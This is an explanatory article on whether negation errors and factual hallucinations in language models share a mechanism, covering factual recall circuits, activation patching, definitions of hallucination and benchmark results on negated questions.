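# Negation errors and factual hallucination in language models: whether they share a mechanism and how evaluations tell them apart

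## What negation errors and hallucinations are, and how models recall facts

A language model is a program trained on a large amount of writing to predict how a text continues. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on these models. A negation error is an answer in which the model ignores or misapplies a "not". A hallucination is fluent output that is false, or that the source given to the model does not support.

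Negation errors and hallucinations are both common. In *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?*, Yoon, Lim and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, on ordinary questions and their negated versions. When a model answered the ordinary question correctly, it gave the same answer to the negated version 37 to 71 percent of the time, depending on the model. One such error is answering "Madrid" to "What is not the capital of Spain?" *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) reports that three popular chatbots hallucinated when asked for the title of Adam Kalai's doctoral dissertation, and none gave the correct title or year.

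One argument is that both errors happen because the model answers by word association and does not check meaning. Judging that argument requires some understanding of how a model gets from a question to an answer.

### From question to answer

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given the tokens so far, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. The software around the model picks one, often the most probable, adds it to the text and runs the model again. This process is called next-word prediction. The probability of an answer several tokens long is the product of each token's probability given everything before it. In this literature, confidence in an answer often means only that this probability is high.

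Inside, the model turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes the lists up through a stack of layers, a few dozen in most of the models discussed below. The numbers it computes on the way are its activations. They differ with every prompt, whereas the model's parameters, the numbers that training fixed, stay the same. Each layer has two parts. Attention heads carry information from one token's position to another. The multilayer perceptron, or MLP, then works on each position separately, and its individual units go by the name of neurons. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) illustrates the division of labour with a landmark: attention brings "Golden Gate" and "Bridge" together at one position, and an MLP combines them into the single concept of the Golden Gate Bridge. (It would be convenient if each neuron stood for one concept. Many respond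 to several unrelated ones.)

Both parts add their results to what is already there. At any one position,

x(ℓ) = x(ℓ−1) + a(ℓ) + m(ℓ)

where x(ℓ) is the list of numbers after layer ℓ, a(ℓ) is what the attention heads contributed and m(ℓ) what the MLP contributed. The model reads its prediction off the last position after the top layer. Only attention moves information between positions, so a "Spain" or a "not" earlier in the question can affect the answer only if attention carries its influence to the end of the prompt, directly or by way of other words.

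### Changing activations and reading them

To learn what an activation does, researchers can change it and see how the output changes, usually through activation patching. *Relation Before Entity* (Agarwal, 2026) gives a simple example. Researchers run the model on a prompt asking for the capital of Japan and save the activations at one position in one layer. They then run it on the same prompt about France, replace the activations at that position and layer with the saved ones, and let the model finish. If it answers "Tokyo", the replaced activations control the answer. Researchers can also measure the size of the effect as the drop in a score between the normal and patched runs, such as the gap in log-probability between two candidate answers. A blunter variant blocks an attention connection or sets a component's output to zero.

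Interventions of this sort give evidence about causes, but a null result is harder to interpret. Models often contain backup routes, so an unchanged answer may only mean that another component produced it.

The other tool reads activations without changing them. A probe is a small classifier that predicts some property of the text from the activations. The simplest kind, the linear probe, multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds up the results. A truth probe is trained to separate true statements from false ones. Probes take little compute and are often accurate, but their results are easy to overinterpret. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) stress that high accuracy shows only that the property can be decoded from the activations. Later layers may never use it, or the probe may have picked up something correlated with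 the property, as word frequency is with part of speech.

One check for this is to train the same probe on random labels and subtract that accuracy from its accuracy on the real labels. If little remains, the probe's success may reflect its own capacity to fit patterns. A stronger check is to intervene by erasing the probe's direction from the activations and testing whether the model's behaviour changes.

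### The factual recall pathway

*Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models* (Geva, Bastings and colleagues, 2023) gives the standard account of how a model retrieves a fact. The study used two older models, GPT-2 and GPT-J, with about 1,200 prompts each. For example, given "Beats Music is owned by", the model should continue with "Apple".

1. In the early layers, the model builds up information about the subject at the subject's last token, "Music".
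2. The relation, "is owned by", reaches the last position of the prompt.
3. In the upper layers, attention heads at the last position extract from the enriched subject the attribute that fits the relation, "Apple".

To study the build-up in the early layers, Geva and colleagues translated the subject's activations into vocabulary words. The words for "Iron Man" included "Marvel", "Avenger" and "Stark". In the middle and upper layers, close to half of the top fifty words for a typical subject also appeared in Wikipedia paragraphs about it. Switching off early MLPs in GPT-2 cut that share by about 88 percent, while switching off attention cut it by less than 30 percent, so most of the build-up comes from the MLPs.

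Blocking attention showed that information about the relation reaches the last position before information about the subject. When the last position could not attend to the subject in the middle-to-upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by as much as 60 percent. Blocking attention to the other words, which express the relation, lowered it by 35 to 45 percent, and the effect came in earlier layers. In 68 percent of the GPT-2 prompts, at least one attention update to the last position already had the final answer as its top word, although that answer ranked only about 1,000th on average in the subject's own activations. The attention heads were therefore selecting one attribute from many, not just copying the top-ranked word.

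Later experiments support this outline but complicate its details. Agarwal patched activations in four newer models of roughly three to eight billion parameters and found the same order, with the relation beginning to determine the output 10 to 16 layers before the specific answer did. In one test, Agarwal moved the last-position activations from a prompt about the language of Japan into a prompt about the capital of France. In the middle layers the result was usually "French", which shows that the patch had transferred the kind of question but not its answer.

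The model gathers information about the subject in a less orderly way than the three steps suggest. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the smallest set of layers that must process a name such as "Angela Merkel" before the model can give her mother tongue. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, most facts needed several layers, often with gaps between them, and most had at least one backup route through deeper layers. The MLPs may not always be the main source either. Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, confirmed the MLPs' role in GPT and Llama models but found that early attention contributed more in Qwen models and in a DeepSeek model derived from one. The Qwen and DeepSeek finding is less certain because severing those attention layers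 had little effect in one test. The researchers attributed this to the method, and a more direct blocking test supported their interpretation.

Two limits of the original study matter more here than exactly which layers are involved. First, Geva and colleagues kept only prompts that the model completed correctly, so the three steps describe successful recall and may not explain false answers. Second, the steps describe how the model completes statements without negation. If the prompt were "Beats Music is not owned by", the steps as described would still lead to "Apple", and some further step would have to suppress that answer.

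### Negation: cue and scope

Linguists describe a negation by its cue and its scope. The cue is the expression that introduces the negation. Besides "not", *Negation in Cognitive Reasoning* (2020) counts prefixes such as "un-" and verbs with a negative meaning, such as "deny", as cues. "Not" makes up 57 percent of all cues and "no" 21 percent, according to *Probing structural constraints of negation in Pretrained Language Models* (2024), which defines the scope as the part of the sentence whose truth value the cue reverses.

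Finding the negation cue is usually easy, but finding its scope can be hard even in a short sentence. *Neural Networks for Cross-lingual Negation Scope Detection* (2018) gives the example "I didn't miss the concert because I was sick but because I was busy." The speaker did miss the concert, and the "n't" negates only the first reason. A model that reported that the speaker had attended would have noticed the negation but applied it to the wrong words. In "I don't think he should come", the "n't" comes before "think", but the sentence normally means that he should not come.

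A model can make a negation error by dropping the cue or by getting the scope wrong. Repeating "Madrid" looks like the cruder failure, and it is easier for researchers to count because they only have to compare two answers.

### Hallucination: false to what?

"Hallucination" has no settled meaning, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) points out that the choice of definition affects what a benchmark measures. The broad definition given at the start, false or unsupported output, covers both answers that contradict facts about the world and answers that contradict a text the user supplied. Surveys such as *Large Language Models Hallucination* (2025) classify the first as factuality errors and the second as faithfulness errors.

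An answer can be factually correct but contradict the source the model was given. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from Meta, gives the example of a user who supplies a document placing the 2024 Summer Olympics on Mars and asks where, according to the document, the games took place. A model that answers "Paris" has given the true location instead of the one in the document.

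Bang and colleagues go further and define hallucination without reference to what is currently true. They count output as a hallucination only if it conflicts with the input or the training data. If a model's training data end in September 2023 and it names Tokyo as the latest host of the Summer Olympics, it is out of date but has not hallucinated. The distinction is practical because the two problems have different remedies. A model that declines to answer when unsure will hallucinate less without knowing any more, while giving it fresh documents adds knowledge. The drawback is that outsiders can seldom inspect the training data, so Bang and colleagues use Wikipedia as a stand-in, assuming that most advanced models have trained on it.

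*The Map of Misbelief* (2025) argues that the split between factuality and faithfulness confuses the source of an error with the test for judging it. This is a problem when a question contains a "not", because a test of correctness cannot show whether the model lacked the fact or had it but failed to apply the negation.

*A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (2025) proposes that anyone using the term specify a reference world, which part of that world the model is supposed to see, and a rule for resolving conflicts between sources. It limits the term to errors that amount to incorrect beliefs about the reference world.

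Fabrication is a type of hallucination in which the model has no stored knowledge of the subject and invents an answer. Bang and colleagues give the example of a request for information about Storyhouse, a Hong Kong bookstore that does not exist. The model responds by praising the store's unique collections.

### Five hard cases

If a model answers "Madrid" to both "What is the capital of Spain?" and "What is not the capital of Spain?", the second answer is a clear negation error. It is also a hallucination in the broad sense, because it implies the false statement "Madrid is not the capital of Spain". The narrower sense in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* seems to exclude it, since the model has stored the correct capital. For the same reason, the answer is not a fabrication.

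In *Strong hallucinations from negation and how to fix them*, Asher and Bhar (2024) define a "strong hallucination" as output that is logically incoherent and so cannot be true whatever the facts are. A model that affirms both that Madrid is the capital and that it is not would count as hallucinating. This definition is useful even without their proof that language models must produce such output. The proof relies on the rule that the probabilities of a claim and its negation should add up to 1. A language model spreads its probability over every possible string of words, so a sentence and its negation together receive less than 1. The arithmetic is correct, but the conclusion depends on treating the probability of a string as a degree of belief. A sentence can be improbable simply because many other sentences were possible.

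*Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompt "Brenda Johnston was born in the city of", which a model with no knowledge of her may complete with "Portland". This answer is a hallucination and a fabrication, and it involves no negation. It differs from saying that Barack Obama was born in Chicago, which is false but draws on a strong learned link between Obama and Chicago.

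If a user asks for a short biography of Marie Curie and the model writes "Marie Curie never won a Nobel Prize," that is a hallucination, since she won two. It isn't a negation error, because the prompt had no "not" for the model to overlook and the "never" in the answer has its normal meaning. If the user had instead asked which of several scientists never won the prize and the model had picked Curie, it might have been a negation error, because the model might have ignored the "never" in the question.

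**A summary can drop a "not" from its source.** For example, the source states that the regulator did not approve a drug, and the summary states that it did. This is both a negation error and a hallucination, because the model ignored a negation and the result contradicts the supplied text. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) uses nearly the reverse case as its standard example, a summary claiming that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine when the article reported its approval. The summary in the first example would misreport its source even if the source were mistaken and the regulator had approved the drug.

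When a model gets a question wrong and also gives a false answer to its negated form, the second answer alone doesn't show what caused the error. Suppose the model wrongly answers "Canberra" to "Which city is not the capital of Australia?" It may have stored the right capital but ignored the "not". It may equally have stored Sydney as the capital, in which case it processed the "not" correctly and was wrong only about the capital. Or it may have guessed.

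Asking the original question, without the "not", helps. If the model answers "Sydney" to that question, it did not give the same answer to both, though it may have stored a wrong fact or guessed both times. A model that has stored Sydney as the capital and ignores the "not" would answer "Sydney" to the negated question and be right by accident. Yoon and colleagues avoid this problem by scoring negation only where the model answered the original question correctly. This excludes many questions, since the eight models answered between 32 and 54 percent of the originals correctly, on average across the test sets.

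## The argument that both errors come from surface association

The scoring method of Yoon and colleagues separates negation errors from missing knowledge, but it does not settle whether negation errors and hallucinations have the same cause. The argument that they do has five steps:

1. Training rewards a language model for learning which words go together.
2. A negated question shares nearly all its words with the original question, so association leads to the same answer.
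3. Where the model has no stored knowledge of the subject, association still supplies a fluent candidate.
4. A model that checked meaning would reject the answer in both cases.
5. So both errors have one cause: the model answers by surface association and does not check meaning.

Surface association is a model's learned tendency to produce words that often occur together, regardless of what the sentence means. The model associates "Madrid" with "capital" and "Spain", so it answers "Madrid" even when the question contains "not". It also associates English-looking names with American cities, so it gives Portland as the birthplace of the unknown Brenda Johnston.

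There is evidence for each of the first four steps, but each needs correcting, and the conclusion would not follow even if all four were true.

### Early tests on BERT

Much of the argument goes back to Kassner and Schütze (2019), who ran two tests in *Negated and Misprimed Probes for Pretrained Language Models*. They mainly tested BERT, a 2018 model that fills in a missing word instead of continuing a text.

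One test inserted a negation into the prompt. BERT-large completed both "Birds can ___" and "Birds cannot ___" with "fly", giving it a slightly higher probability in the negated sentence. For most types of fact and most of the five models tested, negation hardly changed the ranking of candidate words (the correlation was above 0.85). The top word was less stable, with BERT-large keeping it in 0.3 to 54 percent of cases, depending on the type of fact.

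The other test put a misleading word in front of a statement that BERT-large had completed correctly. Given "Talk? Birds can ___", the model filled the blank with "talk". When the misleading word was one of the model's highly ranked wrong answers, accuracy fell from 100 percent to under 40 percent in five of eight sets of facts. Much of the effect remained when twenty neutral sentences separated the misleading word from the statement. Random words usually reduced accuracy far less.

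Kassner and Schütze concluded that the models mostly choose a word that co-occurs with the subject and ignore the negation. This supports step 2. It is not evidence about fabrication, because the misleading-word test used only facts the model had stored.

Their examples also include items on which the model fails one test and passes the other. BERT-large completed "Quran is not a ___ text" with "religious", a negation error, but still correctly answered "religious" when the misleading word "Secular?" came first. For Lexus, it passed the negation test, changing its answer from "Toyota" to "Ferrari" when asked who does *not* own the company, but it named Microsoft as the owner when "Microsoft?" came first. These few examples can't establish how often this happens, but they show that a model can resist one kind of association without resisting the other.

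These results come from BERT, which is tiny by current standards and was not trained to follow instructions. Yoon and colleagues' results show that 2026 models still give repeated answers, but the old explanation for them needs new evidence.

### What training rewards

Step 1 is true but incomplete. Next-word prediction rewards learning any pattern that improves the prediction, including how "not" changes what comes next. That change is not always the one a quiz question requires, because writers tend to deny what a reader might have expected. In "Penguins cannot fly", for example, the strongly associated word "fly" is the right prediction.

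McKenna, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Sources of Hallucination by Large Language Models on Inference Tasks*, give better evidence that pretraining, the initial training on large amounts of text, creates a bias towards the familiar. They asked three models, LLaMA-65B, GPT-3.5 and PaLM-540B, whether one sentence follows from another. For example, "George Bush was the Governor of Texas" implies that he is a politician from Texas. The researchers then replaced the verb phrase in the first sentence with a random one, as in "George Bush resided in Texas", so that the conclusion no longer followed. The models were about twice as likely to accept the conclusion if they also judged it true on its own (1.9, 2.2 and 2.0 times, respectively). LLaMA and PaLM had only been pretrained, so later tuning could not have caused their bias.

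When McKenna and colleagues replaced the names of people and places with other well-known names, which does not change the logic, the share of valid inferences that GPT-3.5 labeled as valid fell from 92 to 55 percent. Telling the models to ignore what they had memorized made little difference.

This is probably not *surface* association, though. A model that accepts the conclusion because it has stored the fact that Bush was a Texas politician is misapplying a true fact. If "association" includes stored facts as well as words that tend to appear together, step 1 becomes easier to defend but much less informative.

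A common addition to step 1 is that negated sentences are rare in training text, so models get little practice with them. Kassner and Schütze tested this by training a BERT model from scratch on an artificial language with equal numbers of positive and negative sentences. The model reproduced about 90 percent of the sentences it had seen but only about 20 percent of new ones. It did equally poorly on new positive and negative sentences, which suggests a general failure to extend the pattern rather than a specific problem with negation. After further training on sentences labelled true or false, it classified every new sentence correctly, so explicit labels were enough for this small model where balanced text was not.

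### Why a "not" can change so little

The inference in step 2 from shared words to a shared answer is too quick, because "not" is also a word and can have its own associations.

A more exact version of the association account makes this clear. Sun, Gai and colleagues (2025), in *Why and How LLMs Hallucinate*, define the association between a sequence of prompt words s and an output o as

Ψ(o, s) = log [ P(o | s is in the prompt) / P(o) ]

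The words in s must keep their order but need not be adjacent. Ψ is zero if their presence does not affect the output and positive if it makes the output more likely. If we assume for simplicity that the sequences act independently, the log-probability of an output is its base value plus the sum of Ψ over every sequence in the prompt.

In "What is not the capital of Spain?", the sequence "capital … Spain" makes "Madrid" more likely. But the prompt also contains "not … capital … Spain", which under the theory could make "Madrid" less likely. To explain why a model would give the same answer with and without "not", the theory must also assume that sequences containing "not" carry too little weight. Negation clearly does carry too little weight in some cases. When Sun and colleagues added the sentence "he never watched the Lion King" to a description of a singer, Olmo-7B assigned a higher probability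 to "Elton John", who wrote songs for the film, despite the word "never".

A "not" usually has some effect inside the model. In *How Language Models Process Negation*, Zhou, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found that negation shifted six open models' preferences in the right direction in at least 95 percent of cases, but the models preferred the right answer only 45 to 58 percent of the time. Step 2 would therefore be more accurate if it said that association often *outweighs* the "not".

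Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, offer a recent theory along these lines. Their example is a prompt describing a physicist who "did not formulate the theory of special relativity", with Enrico Fermi and Albert Einstein as the options. Special relativity goes so strongly with Einstein that a model may choose him anyway. In simplified form, their theorem is

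P(shortcut answer) / P(correct answer) ≳ (π_s / π_c) × r

Here π_s and π_c reflect how often the shortcut pairing and the correct pairing occur in the training text, and r compares how strongly each pairing leads to its answer. If the shortcut pairing is more frequent and leads to its answer at least as strongly, the ratio exceeds 1 and the model favors the wrong answer.

The proof's weak point is its assumption that, once the prompt has brought up the two candidates, the rest of the prompt does not shift the balance between them. In the Einstein example, the rest of the prompt includes "did not formulate", so the theorem assumes that the model disregards the negation. It derives the consequences but can't explain why the model disregards it. Hu and colleagues present the assumption as a special case and accept that stronger evidence in a prompt can overcome the shortcut.

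Their experiments are more persuasive than the theorem. They wrote 2,925 questions about pairs of similar scientists, each with one decisive fact that ruled out a candidate, and tested GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek V3.2. Error rates ranged from 2.5 to 37 percent. In 36 to 80 percent of the errors, depending on the model and its settings, the model answered correctly when asked about the relevant facts separately, so it had the facts but still got the question wrong.

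Simple frequency did not predict which questions those would be. All the models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two. At its higher reasoning setting, GPT-5.2 erred on 8.2 percent of those questions and 13.5 percent of the others. Hu and colleagues infer that the harmful links are between a particular scientist and a particular attribute, such as a prize or an institution. They may be right, but they could not measure those links because they had no access to the training data.

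### What fills the gap when knowledge is missing

Since a model can always produce some answer, step 3 has to make a more specific claim: word statistics determine which answer it produces.

McKenna and colleagues have evidence of this for inference questions. They replaced the names with labels such as "location X", which left the models with almost no remembered statements to draw on. False acceptances became less common overall, but those that remained followed word frequency more closely. The models were 1.6 to 2.0 times more likely to accept a false inference when the phrase in its premise was rarer than the phrase in its conclusion. Specific terms tend to be rarer than general ones ("sprint" is rarer than "run"), so comparing frequencies is a reasonable rule of thumb, though it doesn't depend on what the particular sentences mean. Accepting a false inference is quite different from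 inventing a birthplace, but the result fits the idea that models fall back on cruder statistics when they have no relevant statements memorized.

In this argument, "association" covers two opposite conditions. Sun and colleagues separate hallucinations in which a wrong association is stronger than the right one from those in which neither answer has a strong association and the choice is close to random. The Einstein example belongs to the first group and the Brenda Johnston example to the second. Negation errors also involve strong associations, since Yoon and colleagues found that models repeat an answer more often when they gave it with more confidence. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) reports a similar pattern for false answers, which became more confident and more consistent as the words in the question and answer co-occurred more often. If a model repeats "Madrid" because the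 link is very strong and invents "Portland" because there is hardly any link, the two errors have rather little in common.

Step 3 also doesn't explain why the model gives its weak candidate instead of abstaining. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* offers a different explanation, which is that most tests give no credit for "I don't know", so developers who optimise for test scores end up with models that guess. This incentive can't explain why a model that has stored Spain's capital repeats "Madrid" in answer to the negated question, since that answer is wrong and almost any other city would score.

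### What a check of meaning would catch

To reject "Madrid", a model needs the meaning of the question and a fact it has already stored. Rejecting "Portland" is different, because "Brenda Johnston was born in Portland" is a sensible answer to the question and nothing in its meaning shows that it is false. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023) calls such facts arbitrary, because no rule determines them. If the fact was not in the training data, the model usually cannot work it out, so it needs to check whether it has any grounds for an answer. A model could be able to do this and still be bad at negation, or the reverse.

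Models sometimes judge a fact correctly but write a false sentence about it. In *Say What You Mean!*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2023) tested models on 4,000 everyday facts, half of them negative, such as that lions do not live in the ocean. They asked a yes/no question about each fact and separately asked for a true sentence built from keywords like "lion", "located at" and "ocean". With ten worked examples in the prompt, one version of InstructGPT, a predecessor of ChatGPT, got 85 percent of the negative facts right as yes/no questions but only 61 percent when it had to write the sentence. A typical error was "Lions live in the ocean." The three best models did worst on the negative facts whose keywords occurred together most often, and best on the positive facts whose keywords did.

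The prompt that produced "Lions live in the ocean" had no "not", so the output is not a negation error, but it still matters for step 4. These models could reject the false statement when asked about it directly, so they failed to apply that judgement while writing.

It is less certain how far the yes/no answers reflected a judgement about the facts. When Chen and colleagues gave the models a question in place of the keywords, the written sentences improved to nearly the level of the yes/no answers. Without worked examples, about 85 percent of InstructGPT's sentences then began with "yes" or "no". The model may have been following a familiar pattern of text, in which a question leads to "No, lions do not…". Prompting it to reason step by step raised its score on negative facts from 61 to 71 percent but lowered its score on positive ones from 89 to 84 percent, so part of the gain may have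 come from a greater tendency to write "not". The size of the gap is also out of date. ChatGPT, the newest model in the study, scored 86 percent on the yes/no questions and 78 percent on the sentences.

A more basic objection is that "did not check" is true of every error. It explains why an error wasn't caught, but not what caused it. Proper checking would catch both arithmetic slips and misspelled names, for example, but nobody would conclude that they have the same cause.

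Models may skip the check just as often when they answer correctly. A model can answer "Madrid" to the original question by association alone and be right. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) examines instructions such as not to say "Paris". The model attended more to the forbidden word than to the negation in 90 percent of failures, but also in 93 percent of successes, so this pattern does not explain the failures. To show that a missing check causes the errors, researchers would have to find a process that runs when models get these questions right and fails to run when they get them wrong.

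### A proof that negation leads to hallucination

Asher and Bhar take a more formal route. They argue that mishandled negation is itself a hallucination, which would connect the two errors by definition. In its formal version, their definition of a strong hallucination compares two probabilities:

- μ(p | E) is the probability that the model gives to the string p after the prompt E.
- P_w(p | E) is the probability that p is *true* given E, according to an assignment of probabilities that obeys the laws of logic in some possible state of the world w.

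A model strongly hallucinates that p if μ(p | E) differs significantly from P_w(p | E) for every possible P_w and w. In other words, no possible world would justify the probability the model assigns to p given E.

Their main proposition is that a language model must strongly hallucinate if it gives some probability to strings other than a sentence φ and its negation ¬φ, or if it assigns probabilities to logical truths or to valid steps of reasoning. Every ordinary language model meets both conditions.

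A numerical example shows how the first condition works. Suppose a model gives "Madrid is the capital of Spain" a probability of 0.02 and "Madrid is not the capital of Spain" a probability of 0.001. The other 0.979 goes to all the other strings it might produce. Then

μ(φ) + μ(¬φ) = 0.021, whereas P(φ) + P(¬φ) = 1

for any coherent P, so no coherent assignment agrees with both of the model's numbers. For the second condition, consider a logical truth such as "It is not the case that Madrid both is and is not the capital." Its probability should be 1. There are endlessly many sentences like it, and a distribution over strings can give a probability of 1 to only one of them.

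Besides treating the probability of a string as a degree of belief, the proof has other gaps. The definition concerns a single claim p, but the Madrid example shows a mismatch only for a pair. Some coherent assignment gives φ exactly 0.02, and a different one gives ¬φ exactly 0.001. The definition has to cover sets of claims for this part of the proof to work. (The part about logical truths doesn't have this problem, because every coherent assignment gives them a probability of 1.)

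A more serious problem is that the proof concerns the probabilities models assign, not the answers they give. Asher and Bhar define a model as affirming whichever string the software selects from the distribution, so a model can give low probabilities to a sentence and its negation without affirming both. A model that answers "Lisbon" to the negated question has the same mismatch in its probabilities as one that repeats "Madrid". The proposition therefore applies equally to every model and can't explain why some of Yoon and colleagues' models repeated their answers far more often than others.

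A second proposition extends the result to chains of reasoning. If each valid step has a probability below 1, the probability of the whole chain shrinks as it gets longer. Ten steps at 0.95 each have a combined probability of about 0.60. The chance of at least one error therefore grows with length when the software picks steps at random. Asher and Bhar conclude that the model will eventually rank an irrelevant step above a valid one, but this doesn't follow, because the valid step could still be the most probable every time, at 0.95.

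Their proposed repair is more informative about the common-cause argument than the proofs are. It takes a model's five most likely completions of the positive sentence and changes each probability p to 1 − p for the negated sentence. If the model gives Paris 0.8, Toulouse 0.15 and Marseille 0.05 as the capital of France, the negated values are 0.2, 0.85 and 0.95, and the model completes "The capital of France is not" with "Marseille". Without the repair, RoBERTa-large, a successor to BERT, repeated its answer to the positive sentence on 1,038 of 2,926 negated prompts. With the repair it never did, which is unsurprising because the method reverses the ranking.

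But the method relies on the positive answers being right. Suppose a model wrongly gives Sydney 0.8 and Canberra 0.05 as the capital of Australia. The repaired model would offer Canberra as a city that is not the capital. It would apply the "not" correctly but still state a falsehood, because the repair doesn't correct the model's mistake about the capital.

### Four meanings of "shared mechanism"

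The claim that the two errors share a mechanism could mean any of four things: the same training pressure causes both, the same components inside the model produce both, the model lacks a check that would catch both, or both merely fit the same description. These meanings lead to different predictions.

| What the errors share | Which questions fail | Which models fail | Which components matter | Does repairing one error repair the other? |
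|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training pressure | Those where training text strongly favours a wrong answer | Both error rates move together when developers change the pretraining | None in particular | Yes, if the repair changes the pretraining; a later fix may help only one |
| Internal components | Those where the shared components push hardest for a wrong answer | Models in which those components have the most influence make more of both errors | The same ones for both errors | A change to those components affects both errors, though perhaps in opposite directions |
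| A missing check | Those where the first candidate is wrong and the check would reveal it | Models that review their answers make fewer of both errors | A checking process that runs in successes and not in errors | Yes, without adding any knowledge |
| A description only | No link beyond general difficulty | Both rates may still fall as models improve | Different ones for each error | No |

The claim that both errors come from the same training pressure is the easiest of these to believe and claims the least, since nearly everything a language model does goes back to pretraining in some way. The two errors could come from the same pressure and still hardly ever occur on the same subject, because a model has a strong answer to repeat even when the prompt is negated if a fact is heavily discussed, but may make one up if the fact is obscure.

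Even if both errors involve the same components, one repair might not fix both. The attention heads that retrieve "Madrid" help the model answer correctly when the question has no "not". Weakening them for all questions might make the model less likely to repeat that answer under negation, but it might also make the model get more ordinary questions wrong. Researchers therefore need to test any such change on both kinds of question and record whether performance improves or worsens on each.

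The missing check is the possibility closest to what the original argument means. It also most needs to be divided, because comparing an answer with the question is different from checking whether there are any grounds for the answer. A single check that compares the answer with the question might catch both "Madrid" and "Einstein", but it would miss "Portland".

Comparing error rates across models is a weak test of this argument, since larger and better-trained models tend to improve at many things at once. Repairs provide better evidence, provided that researchers say which hallucinations they repaired. *The Impact of Negated Text on Hallucination with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that editing models' stored facts slightly reduced errors in some conditions but did not remove their bias on negated text. Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026) found in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*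 that existing remedies work far better on false answers that rewording the question can correct than on those that no rewording corrects. If a remedy helped with negation and with the correctable false answers, but not with the others, that would support the view that the first two share a failure to use stored knowledge and that fabrication needs a separate explanation.

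## How models process negation and why they repeat the original answer

According to the common-cause argument, a repeated "Madrid" is a sign that the model answered as if the "not" were missing. Several research groups have traced the effect of "not" through the layers of open models and found that it nearly always changes the computation, but often by too little to change the answer.

### How often models repeat an answer

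Yoon and colleagues built their test from six existing benchmarks. PopQA and RippleEdits cover facts about the real world, PhantomWiki and SynthWorlds require reasoning over texts about invented people, and GQA and PTR contain questions about images. The researchers inserted "not", "n't", "never" or "by no means" into each question. They then used GPT-5.6 Luna to remove negated versions that were ungrammatical, ambiguous or changed in meaning by more than the negation. "Never" caused most of the rejections because it adds a reference to time as well as negation, as in "What is never the capital of India?" This left 105,048 pairs of original and negated questions.

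Each model answered the original and negated questions of a pair in separate runs. The answer change rate is the share of pairs in which the model gave a different answer to the negated question, counting only pairs whose original question it answered correctly. Another score measures how often the new answer was of the right type, such as a city, whether or not it was correct.

| Model | Original questions correct (%) | Answer change rate (%) | New answer of the right kind (%) |
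|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 32.6 | 39.1 | 94.3 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 41.9 | 47.4 | 96.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 44.8 | 62.6 | 97.8 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 47.2 | 52.9 | 96.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.3 | 28.9 | 87.2 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 32.4 | 46.0 | 93.4 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 52.3 | 48.0 | 95.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 54.3 | 60.3 | 95.3 |

(Llama and OLMo cannot read images, so their averages cover only the four text benchmarks.)

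Larger Gemma models changed their answers more often, but neither commercial model did better than Gemma 3 27B. The averages also hide large differences between benchmarks. Claude Sonnet 5 changed 66 percent of its answers on PopQA but only 35 percent on SynthWorlds, and GPT-5.6 Luna changed 55 and 32 percent. When an answer did change, it was nearly always of the right kind, so the "not" had not simply thrown the models off. (People seldom ask what is not the capital of a country, and whether such questions are a fair test is a separate issue.)

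Two patterns in the errors need explaining. First, as already mentioned, models repeat confident answers more often, though how much more varies by model. Second, models tend to give one favorite answer to many negated questions of the same type. If the favorite for cities is "Paris", it will usually be right for negated questions about Spain but wrong for those about France. When the favorite was also the original answer, models changed their answer less often in 42 of the 44 combinations of model and benchmark that the researchers could compare.

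### From the "not" to the end of the prompt

To trace the route that the "not" takes, Yoon and colleagues patched activations in Gemma 3 12B, using 1,540 pairs on which the model had successfully changed its answer. They measured the model's preference on a prompt x as a gap in log-probability:

g(x) = log P("Paris" | x) − log P("Madrid" | x)

They then replaced part of the computation on the negated question with the matching part from the original question, and calculated how far the gap moved back:

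shift = [g(negated) − g(patched)] / [g(negated) − g(original)]

Suppose the gap is 2 on the negated question and −8 on the original, a difference of 10. If the patch lowers the gap on the negated question from 2 to 0.5, the shift is 1.5/10, or 15 percent. A shift of 100 percent would mean the patch had undone the whole effect of "not".

The largest effects came in this order:

1. In layers 8 to 11, attention carries the influence of the "not" to the words that set the kind of answer, "the capital of". Patching this route gave a shift of 15.1 percent.
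2. In layers 22 to 25, attention carries it from those words to the end of the prompt (21.9 percent). A route through the remaining words of the prompt had an equally large effect.
3. In layers 28 to 31, the last position takes in less from "Spain" (15.6 percent).

The direct route from the "not" to the end of the prompt gave a shift of only 1.3 percent. Each figure comes from a separate intervention, and the routes interact, so the percentages do not add up to a total.

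In the factual recall pathway that Geva and colleagues described, negation seemed to need an extra step to suppress the original answer. The new results suggest instead that "not" becomes part of the relation and alters recall while it is happening. *How Language Models Compute Negation* (2026) reached the same conclusion by intervening on Gemma-3 and Qwen3 models, using factual statements and their negations. It found no separate mechanism that flips the answer at the last position. Negation first merged with the relation, moved to the last position in the middle-to-late layers, and then shifted the model away from the original answer, notably by lowering attention to the subject.

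The third step in the list could occur because the last position attends less to "Spain" or because the activations at "Spain" hold less information about Madrid. Yoon and colleagues tested the two separately and found that the change in attention accounted for most of the effect. The activations at "Spain" still hold the information about Madrid, but less of it reaches the last position.

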